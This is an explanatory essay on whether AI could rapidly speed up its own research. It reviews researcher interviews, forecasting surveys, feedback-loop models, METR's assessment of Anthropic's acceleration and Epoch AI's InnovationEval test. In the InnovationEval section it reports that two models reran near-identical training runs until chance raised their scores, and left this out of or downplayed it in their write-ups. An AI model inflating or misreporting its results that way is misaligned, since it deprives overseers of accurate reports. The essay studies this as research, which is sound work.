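The question covers progress in AI, whereas the speed-up question covers all technology. Fields that depend on slow experiments probably gain less from extra researchers than AI does, so the exponent for technology as a whole may be lower. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of technological progress in a decade would require a 600-fold increase in effort, which would correspond to an exponent of about 0.36.

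The feedback loop has the opposite effect. The 88-fold calculation assumes that research effort grows only when people buy chips and run more machines. In an intelligence explosion, each improvement in AI would also add to the effort, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Whether the doublings then keep speeding up depends on how much effort each improvement adds. Researchers use formal models of software feedback to try to estimate that amount, but the surveys have never included a question about it.

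## The reasons researchers give for and against rapid acceleration

The ESPAI shows how likely researchers think rapid acceleration is, but gives few of their reasons. Three small interview studies from 2024 and 2025 report more. Most researchers in these studies expected AI to speed up AI research. They disagreed about whether each improvement would bring the next one sooner, and about what would hold research back once machines did most of the work.

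### The 2025 interviews

The largest of the three studies is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026). They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven had written papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, the loop Good described, in which machines design better machines. Eight came from workshops at two machine-learning conferences. The other ten came through recommendations from earlier participants and contacts at MATS, a Berkeley training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

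Seven participants worked at a "frontier" company, meaning xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students. Three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field read the transcripts, tagged recurring ideas and counted the interviews in which each one appeared. He developed the tags alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed with him. For the charts that group participants by position, the team had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify the transcripts one at a time, with "no clear position" as an option.

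| View or topic | Interviews (of 25) |
|---|---|
| Automated AI research is among the most severe and urgent AI risks | 20 |
| It would make other AI risks worse | 18 |
| AI would develop faster than people can understand or control it | 17 |
| Technical doubts about explosive growth | 16 |
| Having good research ideas is a different skill from carrying them out | 15 |
| Computing power as a possible limit | 11 |
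| Data as a possible limit | 5 |
| Clear dismissal of recursive self-improvement | 2 |

Of the 25 people, 20 called automated AI research one of the most urgent risks and 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have done both. The two views are consistent, since someone who gives explosive growth a 20 percent chance can doubt that it will happen and still worry about it more than anything else.

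The questions may have encouraged both answers. The interviewer brought up *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from assisting researchers to far surpassing them within a year, before asking whether participants expected an intelligence explosion. He then asked, "Are you skeptical of parts?", and most people can find something to doubt in a complicated argument when asked.

Field and colleagues also defined an intelligence explosion differently from the ESPAI's argument. They described it to participants as AI developing better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people. This definition sets no deadline, doesn't require a tenfold speedup, and concerns AI capabilities rather than technology in general. A researcher who thinks this process will take thirty years could expect an intelligence explosion in this sense but reject the ESPAI's argument, which allows less than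 five years.

### Why AI research might speed itself up

Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same path, in which AI goes from helping with programming to doing research on its own. Participant 1, who works at a frontier company, thought a model that is really good at coding is already close to being very good at AI research.

Coding might matter so much partly because it takes up a lot of researchers' time. In earlier interviews for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how they spend their time. All of them stressed how much time they spend coding and debugging, even in senior roles. Forming hypotheses and planning are just as important but seem to take much less time, so a machine that could only program would still take over a large part of the job.

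Owen's participants agreed that engineering would drive automation over the following five years, but disagreed on how far it would go. Two expected AI agents to write code and run experiments from a description in plain English. Four expected assistants that would be helpful but could fully automate only a few tasks. The other two expected only a modest effect on research, and one called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent an extremely optimistic upper limit.

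The two most optimistic researchers were closest to the truth, and it took two years instead of five. Staff at leading AI companies now hand core research tasks to teams of AI systems, and some hand over all their coding, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). This is a reason to give less weight to objections that rest on what AI could not do in 2024, though it doesn't show that the optimists are right about what comes next.

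Several of the researchers Field interviewed based their expectations on a trend measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that AI can complete. Participant 1 assumed that this time doubles every four months and would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. That would take 20 months, so AI would be doing a week's work at a time by about the spring of 2027.

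A trend like this could continue for years without an explosion, because steady doubling requires no feedback loop. Participant 1 argued separately for the loop, saying that once models can judge their own answers well enough, they can improve without waiting for people, and human time, now one of the main constraints on progress, "will drop out".

*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later essay on the same interviews, adds that AI research suits machines unusually well. Unlike a poem, a program can be checked automatically by seeing whether it runs, so developers can test millions of attempts and train models on the results.

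Twelve of the 21 participants who clearly addressed the question expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. One professor described much of these researchers' work as a "humongous search" through the settings that affect how a model trains and runs. He saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does.

### Good ideas, computing power and data

Field writes in the essay that the interviewees do not disagree about whether recursive improvement is possible. Two of them dismissed it, but his description fits most of the others, who disagreed about whether and how soon improvements would build on one another.

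Sceptics most often doubted that this would happen soon because it might require a breakthrough. They thought AI lacked "creativity" or "taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Participant 17, a PhD student, said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while machine-learning models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ideas in advance, so there are few reliable examples to train on.

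Two other participants thought that AI can already produce many ideas and that the difficulty lies in discarding the bad ones. If they are right, progress would depend on computing power, because the surest way to find out whether an idea works is to try it.

People could supply the judgment that machines lack. But if they kept choosing at their present speed, that step would limit the overall speed-up, as in Amdahl's law. Progress could still speed up dramatically, but it could not keep accelerating into an explosion unless machines also got better at choosing.

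Computing power came up in 11 of Field's interviews, more often than any other physical limit. Some of these participants saw it as an engineering problem that more investment could solve, while others saw it as a real barrier to explosive growth.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Most said the main constraint on progress was the time experiments take to run. One said his company already had a queue of experiments waiting for computers, which more researchers would lengthen.

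The five also suggested ways around the constraint. Machines could catch subtle bugs before an experiment ran, stop failing experiments early, and test more ideas on small models, where writing the code takes more work than running it. But small experiments can mislead. One researcher pointed out that training models on people's ratings of their answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tested the method only on small models might have abandoned it.

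Chan and colleagues write that a software-driven intelligence explosion looks impossible if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They add that nobody outside the AI companies has the data to say whether they do.

Participants in five of Field's interviews raised data as a limit. Participant 3, a company researcher who saw few other limits, thought data might determine how far self-improvement could go. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text from the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, but in biology they may have to wait for laboratory results.

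Participant 6, another company researcher, saw self-improvement as a gradual change already under way. He said people wrongly imagine a single starting point, something that "one day somebody will try" and get working. If he is right, the acceleration could still be large, but governments and the public would have more warning.

### What 900 times the labour would buy

Forethought's interviews are especially useful because the interviewers asked for numbers. Participants were asked to imagine that their company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much research labour, while its computing power for experiments kept growing at the usual rate. The copies ran on separate computers, so they did not use any of the computing power meant for experiments.

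The researchers then estimated how long it would take to make a given amount of AI progress. The last column follows from their answers.

| Researcher | Progress at the old pace | Time needed with 900 times the labour | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years | 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years | 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years | 1.5 years | 3.3 times |
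| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 years | 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years | 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

All of these are far below 900, and also below what the 2016 ESPAI answers about research effort would suggest. Those answers implied that AI progress grows with roughly the square root of effort, so 900 times the labour would make it a little over 30 times faster. The interviewees apparently expected the shortage of computing power to hold back extra researchers sooner than the square-root rule implies.

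Researchers 4 and 5 disagreed about whether progress would slow down or speed up over time. Researcher 4 expected the first three years' worth of progress in under four months. The next seven years' worth would take about three more years, only two or three times the old pace, because machines would quickly find the easy improvements and then be held back by a lack of computing power. Researcher 5 expected the first three years' worth to take a year and the next seven years' worth to take at most another year. Researcher 1 also expected progress to speed up, though from a much slower start.

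Only the kind of acceleration that Researchers 1 and 5 described could become an explosion. But the scenario described machines with human-level skill and a fixed head start, without specifying whether later, better models would join the workforce. The estimates may therefore leave out much of the feedback loop.

Forethought found the five through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress over the next decade. Even with 900 times the labour, only two of them mentioned a speed-up of tenfold or more for any period without also giving a lower figure. One was glad to hear that others also expected computing power to be a bottleneck, because "the vision of a software-only singularity just sounds terrifying".

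### Companies and universities

The clearest division in Field's interviews was between researchers at frontier companies and academics. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvement. Academics' views varied more, and several saw major obstacles.

All the company researchers said they regularly discussed the subject at work, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics described the opposite. Participant 18, a PhD student, said anyone who raises the idea of an intelligence explosion at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor said academic culture rewards criticism, so people who don't criticise seem to know too little.

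Participants offered three explanations for the difference, and each suggests trusting a different group:

- People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. If so, company researchers' agreement with one another is weak evidence, because their employers partly selected them for it.
- Company researchers see new systems months before anyone else, and have watched earlier objections fail. This is a reason to give their views extra weight.
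- Companies need to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Participants promised anonymity have less reason to do so, but they may have absorbed the optimism of the people around them.

Academics have incentives too. If ridicule keeps them from discussing an explosion, it may also keep them from thinking about it carefully.

Industry researchers were underrepresented in the ESPAI, so if they are more likely to expect an explosion, a more balanced sample would have given somewhat higher answers. But a larger study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), did not find the same division. LEAP is a monthly survey of more than 300 experts by the Forecasting Research Institute. In its first three rounds, the institute made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. Only 32 showed a statistically significant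 difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

The two results are compatible. Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies, and the questions covered AI progress and adoption in general. Researchers could agree about how widely people will use AI in 2030 and still disagree about recursive self-improvement.

Some prominent academics share the companies' concern. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Barto and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, conclude that the evidence is consistent with a software-driven explosion. In July 2026, according to Field's essay, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". According to the text in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signers added that it is hard to predict how much this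 would speed up progress, so they were not endorsing any particular forecast of an explosion. The signatures also don't show how many colleagues disagreed.

Field's 25 interviews cannot show what share of AI researchers hold any of these views either. Even if the sample were random, a result of 20 out of 25 would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points in either direction. It was far from random, because the team looked for people who had published on self-improving AI and asked participants to suggest others who had thought deeply about it or disagreed with them. That is a good way to collect arguments, but the counts depend on whom the team happened to reach. The comparison between companies and universities is based on seven current company researchers and nine academics.

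The counts also don't measure how strongly participants held a view, or what those who didn't mention it thought. Data came up in five interviews, but the other twenty participants may have considered it unimportant or run out of time.

### What forecasting panels expected

Members of forecasting panels give probabilities, as ESPAI respondents do, but they usually spend longer on each question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made forecasts and argued about them in teams over several months. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. The rest were experts on AI and other risks.

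The teams discussed some of the same arguments as the interviewees. Those who thought advanced AI might emerge suddenly cited recursive self-improvement. Others expected diminishing returns to make the last stretch to human-level AI especially hard.

A survey after the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, included questions close to the ESPAI's. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the wording and the median answers. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a state in which "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or in which AI has brought about an equally profound transformation. "Transformative AI" required world economic output in some year to be more than 15 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a slump would not count.

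| Event | Superforecasters (78) | All experts (58–59) | AI experts (23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| Growth above 15% in a year by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

Assuming explosive growth requires AGI, dividing the second row by the first gives a rough chance of explosive growth by 2070 if AGI arrives by then. That chance is about 29 percent for superforecasters, 64 percent for all experts and 75 percent for AI experts. The last figure is close to the ESPAI's 80 percent for a technological speed-up within thirty years of HLMI. Superforecasters seem to have doubted both that AGI would arrive and that it would transform the economy quickly.

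These ratios are unreliable, however, because the forecasts in the last two rows contradict each other. Both rows describe the same event, which can't be less likely to happen by 2100 than by 2070, yet all three groups gave the later date a lower probability, and AI experts gave it only a third as much. Even after months of forecasting, people may have thought about AI's possible effects when asked about "transformative AI", and about how rarely economies grow by 15 percent when asked directly about growth.

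METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly about faster AI research in a pilot study. They questioned eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting, and ten superforecasters, about "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a developer doubles the computing power for a model and also finds algorithms that need half as much, effective compute rises fourfold.

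Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That would make progress three times faster. For example, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year (an invented figure), it would have to grow a thousandfold a year. The deadline is also tight, since the two years would have to begin by the start of 2027.

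The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When participants supposed that AI could outperform people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, but the experts' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. Experts put the chance of a threefold acceleration above 50 percent only if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Perhaps they thought that a few tasks left to people would be enough to slow everything down, as happens in Jones's model.

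The two groups disagreed much more about what would follow. Experts' median estimates for extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, were above 18 percent, and superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even when both groups supposed that AI progress had become ten times faster, because many superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. A superforecaster with this view could accept the feedback loop in AI research and still give a low answer to the ESPAI's speed-up question, because that question concerns technology worldwide.

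Superforecasters' record on AI so far gives little reason to put extra weight on their caution. They and the experts did about equally well overall on 38 tournament questions resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on several standard tests.

LEAP's members made a similar mistake in late 2025, in a round of questions about whether AI might cause an explosion of AI capabilities by improving its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them to forecast possible signs of an explosion, such as scores on a set of hard programming problems, rather than its probability. The median expert expected the best score to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*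 acknowledges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

An earlier LEAP question came closer to the subject. It described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030, including a "rapid" scenario in which AI completes years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Members predicted "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description as the closest to reality. The average expert predicted that 23 percent would choose the rapid scenario and 28 percent the slow one. These figures are not estimates of the chance that either scenario would happen.

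The institute at first reported these figures as probabilities and corrected them after readers objected. An expert who is certain that AI will progress moderately might still answer 23 percent if she expects about a quarter of her fellow panelists to disagree. Another might be unsure what will happen but expect everyone to agree once it has. The 23 percent therefore cannot be compared with the ESPAI's medians, which estimate how likely rapid acceleration is.

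## How the expectations compare with models and measurements of AI-assisted AI research

The ESPAI's questions are about acceleration after HLMI, but AI research already seems to be accelerating in at least one company. Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to a METR analysis that AP (2026) reported in November. HLMI has not arrived, so the two-year and thirty-year periods that the survey counts from it have not begun.

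### Acceleration before HLMI

AI can speed up AI research long before it can do everything else, including physical work such as wiring a house, because most AI research happens on computers and is often easy to check. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems' share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

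In a July note, METR (2026) estimated how much Anthropic's research output had grown, given that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of the job, so research output must have grown by less. Cobb–Douglas, a standard economic formula, raises each input to a power equal to its share of the work. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times the research output. METR found an increase of more than twofold in every model it tried, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. If half of the new lines were padding, the Cobb–Douglas figure would fall to 2.

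Research can speed up a good deal while people still do much of the work. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

Early acceleration makes low estimates of the chance of a dramatic speed-up after HLMI ambiguous. A researcher could answer 5 percent for the two years after HLMI because they expect the main speed-up to be over before HLMI, or because they think an intelligence explosion is impossible.

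### When a feedback loop speeds up and when it fades

The simplest models of an intelligence explosion include only software improvements, not new chips or factories. In these models, a company has a fixed stock of chips, which run AI systems that do AI research. If those systems make the software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. The larger workforce then looks for the next improvement, which is harder to find because the easy ones have already been made.

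The central quantity, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, but the workforce has also doubled, so it takes the same amount of time. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work required, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, the work required grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps rising.

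The table gives one example on each side. In both, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate that Chan and colleagues use for how long AI training efficiency takes to double. Both also assume that twice as many researchers do twice as much work. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

| | *r* = 1.4 | *r* = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | 1.64 times | 2.58 times |
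| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.7 months | 5.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2 months | 12.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 weeks | 45 months |
| All ten doublings | 22 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient in both cases, but only the first company reaches that level before most governments could pass a law about it.

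Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general model, in which software quality *A* grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *E* is the amount of research labour, *λ* measures how much it helps to have more researchers at once, and *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Once machines do all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*), so it rises as the software improves if *λ* is larger than *β*. In this model *r* is *λ*/*β*, so the threshold is again 1.

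The values come from earlier work by Ho and Whitfill, who estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research. The averages are 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, so each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last, and AI progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

But a *λ* of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new colleague made the others more productive. The economic model behind such calculations, described in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), limits *λ* to at most 1 to allow for duplicated work. Answers to the ESPAI's question about research inputs implied a *λ* of only about 0.5. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17. If *λ* is 1 and *β* stays at 1.01, *r* falls just below the threshold and progress does not accelerate.

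Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90 percent intervals are much wider (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21), and two of the three include values below the threshold, at which the loop fades. The estimates also rely on an indirect measure of research labour, the number of people who had published papers in each subfield. If researchers from neighbouring fields contributed and their number grew at a different rate, the estimate of *r* would be wrong.

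Taken literally, the left-hand column of the table leads to infinitely many doublings within about 25 months. Ord knows of nobody in the field who seems to expect that. He says the result arises because the calculation omits the *generation time*, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, and the new model cannot help design its successor until it exists. With a fixed generation time, each generation might still improve on the last by a larger factor, so progress could accelerate for a long time, but it could not reach infinity on a particular date. Companies can shorten the loop by repeatedly improving one model after its main training run, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

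Ord also shows that faster-than-exponential growth does not have to end in a singularity, a date at which growth becomes infinite. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *A* × log *A*, for example, growth outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite. Much of the argument about singularities therefore depends on the fact that economists usually write the equation as a power of *A*. Society might find growth equally hard to keep up with whether or not it ends in a singularity.

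All these examples assume that machines do all of the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), whose model Ord mentions, instead assume that people and machines share the work and that the machines' share grows. That growth can speed up research for a while even if *r* is below 1, because each newly automated task adds labour. A few years of acceleration would therefore not prove that the loop can sustain itself. In later work that covers hardware as well as software, Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that sufficiently fast automation could produce an explosion even if some tasks remained hard to automate, though nobody has good data on which tasks those would be.

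### Whether a shortage of chips would stop the loop

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and a loop that improves only software does not add chips. This objection affects the estimates of *r* as well as the forecast. The estimates come from years in which companies had more researchers and far more computing power, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have depended on the chips. If half of the effect came from computing power, an *r* estimated at 1.4 would actually be 0.7, and the loop would fade once the supply of chips stopped growing.

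More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but it may not let a company run more useful experiments. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it is a fixed fraction of the size of the company's largest training run. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many experiments of the old size. But its largest training run also achieves twice as much, so useful experiments have to double in size, and the company cannot run more of them than before. This is roughly the case in which Whitfill and Wu's 2025 analysis, as Chan and colleagues summarise it, rules out an explosion driven by software alone.

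The usual reply is that experiments don't have to grow like that. Researchers already predict how large models will behave from very small ones, and millions of AI researchers could look for better ways to do this. They could also favour ideas that need little computing power, or improve algorithms by reasoning without any experiments. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates of *r* leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, so the true value would be higher than those estimates.

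The objection is stronger against an explosion than against a large speed-up. Machines that catch bugs and choose experiments well get more out of each chip, but progress can keep accelerating only if that gain keeps growing. The reply describes how this could happen, but only the AI companies have the records that would show whether it has.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

METR's staff have seen some of those records. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis.

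The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also rests on evidence other than the index, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

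Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores are consistent with a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at the old rate. Unreleased internal models make that explanation much harder to defend. This matters because a feedback loop should produce lasting acceleration, whereas one large jump could come from one good idea.

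METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If both that estimate and the 1.9 figure are right, AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025, but METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

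That finding is evidence against the view that a shortage of chips already limits research so much that AI can't help. It doesn't show what would happen if the number of chips were fixed, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz adds that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, the part most relevant to whether the acceleration will continue. Even the redacted evidence may not be decisive, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

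A doubling of AI progress implies a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Her reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to become three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
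2. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If they matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times.

This is close to the twelvefold increase that Anthropic's staff informally report. Their reports are weak evidence because people may misjudge their own productivity. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

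The third step also shows why a lasting doubling would not establish that *r* is above 1. AI's contribution could grow every month as it took over more tasks, but that growth could all be offset by the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, the company meets it when progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The doubling can be either expected or already observed.

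In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible but thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

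At the start of November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, and that it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and adds less to METR's estimate than it might seem to. The difference between an observed figure of 1.97 and 2.03 matters for the policy but very little for a theory of intelligence explosions. No one can measure the speed of AI progress that precisely.

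### What AI can do without people

Speeding up human researchers is easier than replacing them. Epoch AI tested the harder task with InnovationEval, which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and told them to invent a new way of improving a model after its main training run, without internet access. For comparison, it used a recent method by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper about that method.

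Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain over an existing baseline. A more generous assessment puts this at 35 percent, but Sol's technique made training much slower and seems to be copied from older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until random variation produced a higher score. Their notes show that they recognised the problem, but Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. If people have to check every result, their time again limits how fast the research can go.

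Carrying out a good idea was also difficult. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised the human method from their training data, yet neither fully matched it. Astra came closest by rebuilding part of it, while Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. Some of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues saw the problem differently, and thought that machines could carry out research but lacked the taste to choose good ideas.

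The test covers only one invention, and it compares Sol with a human method that succeeded and was published. Most researchers with the same budget might also have failed to find a method that good, so the 15 percent figure does not mean that Sol is worth 15 percent of a researcher.

OpenAI's accounts are similarly mixed. Fortune (2026) reported that, in a September post on research acceleration, the company gave an unusually detailed view of how much AI research it had automated and admitted that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

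In November, OpenAI followed up with *Research acceleration* (2026), which measures research inputs, such as the use of AI agents, separately from outputs, such as experiments and scores on a capability index. This is useful because a company could spend ten times as much on agents and get only slightly better models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest review of public models, that measuring the models is also becoming harder.

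The findings from METR and Epoch AI are compatible because people at Anthropic can choose the direction, discard bad results and let AI do the tasks it is good at, while Epoch AI removed people from the process. Epoch AI's result is more relevant to the models with a threshold at *r* = 1, which assume full automation. METR's is more relevant to how much research can accelerate before full automation. Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains from automation have not yet reached the level at which an explosion could begin, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

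### From faster AI progress to the survey's forecasts

These measurements bear most directly on the argument question of the three ESPAI questions, because the feedback loop it describes can start before HLMI. Under the argument, progress becomes ten times as fast in five years, which requires its speed to rise by about 58 percent a year. METR's interval for Anthropic, a rise of 50 to 180 percent in roughly a year, is mostly above that rate. Researchers who rejected the argument in 2023 because they thought AI could not noticeably speed up its own development now have good reason to reconsider.

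But the argument is about technological progress in general, and its premise is that AI does nearly all research and development. Even inside Anthropic, AI was completing only about a quarter of that work with high-level supervision in August 2026. One year of faster progress also cannot show whether the next year will bring an equal increase.

The speed-up in the survey question would require a larger change across a much wider range of fields. Cotra's method implies that software progress would have to become 19 times as fast to make AI progress alone ten times as fast, again assuming that half of past progress came from software. That would take about 360 times the research labour, without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Medicine, energy and manufacturing would also have to speed up, and they depend on trials and construction that a better language model does not shorten much.

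None of this tests the survey's estimates of 20 percent within two years of HLMI and 80 percent within thirty, because they are conditional on machines that do not exist yet. The superhuman question is even further from anything METR or Epoch AI measured. AECI covers well-specified tasks, where a computer can often mark the answer. A faster rise in those scores is very little evidence about when a robot will become vastly cheaper than an electrician.
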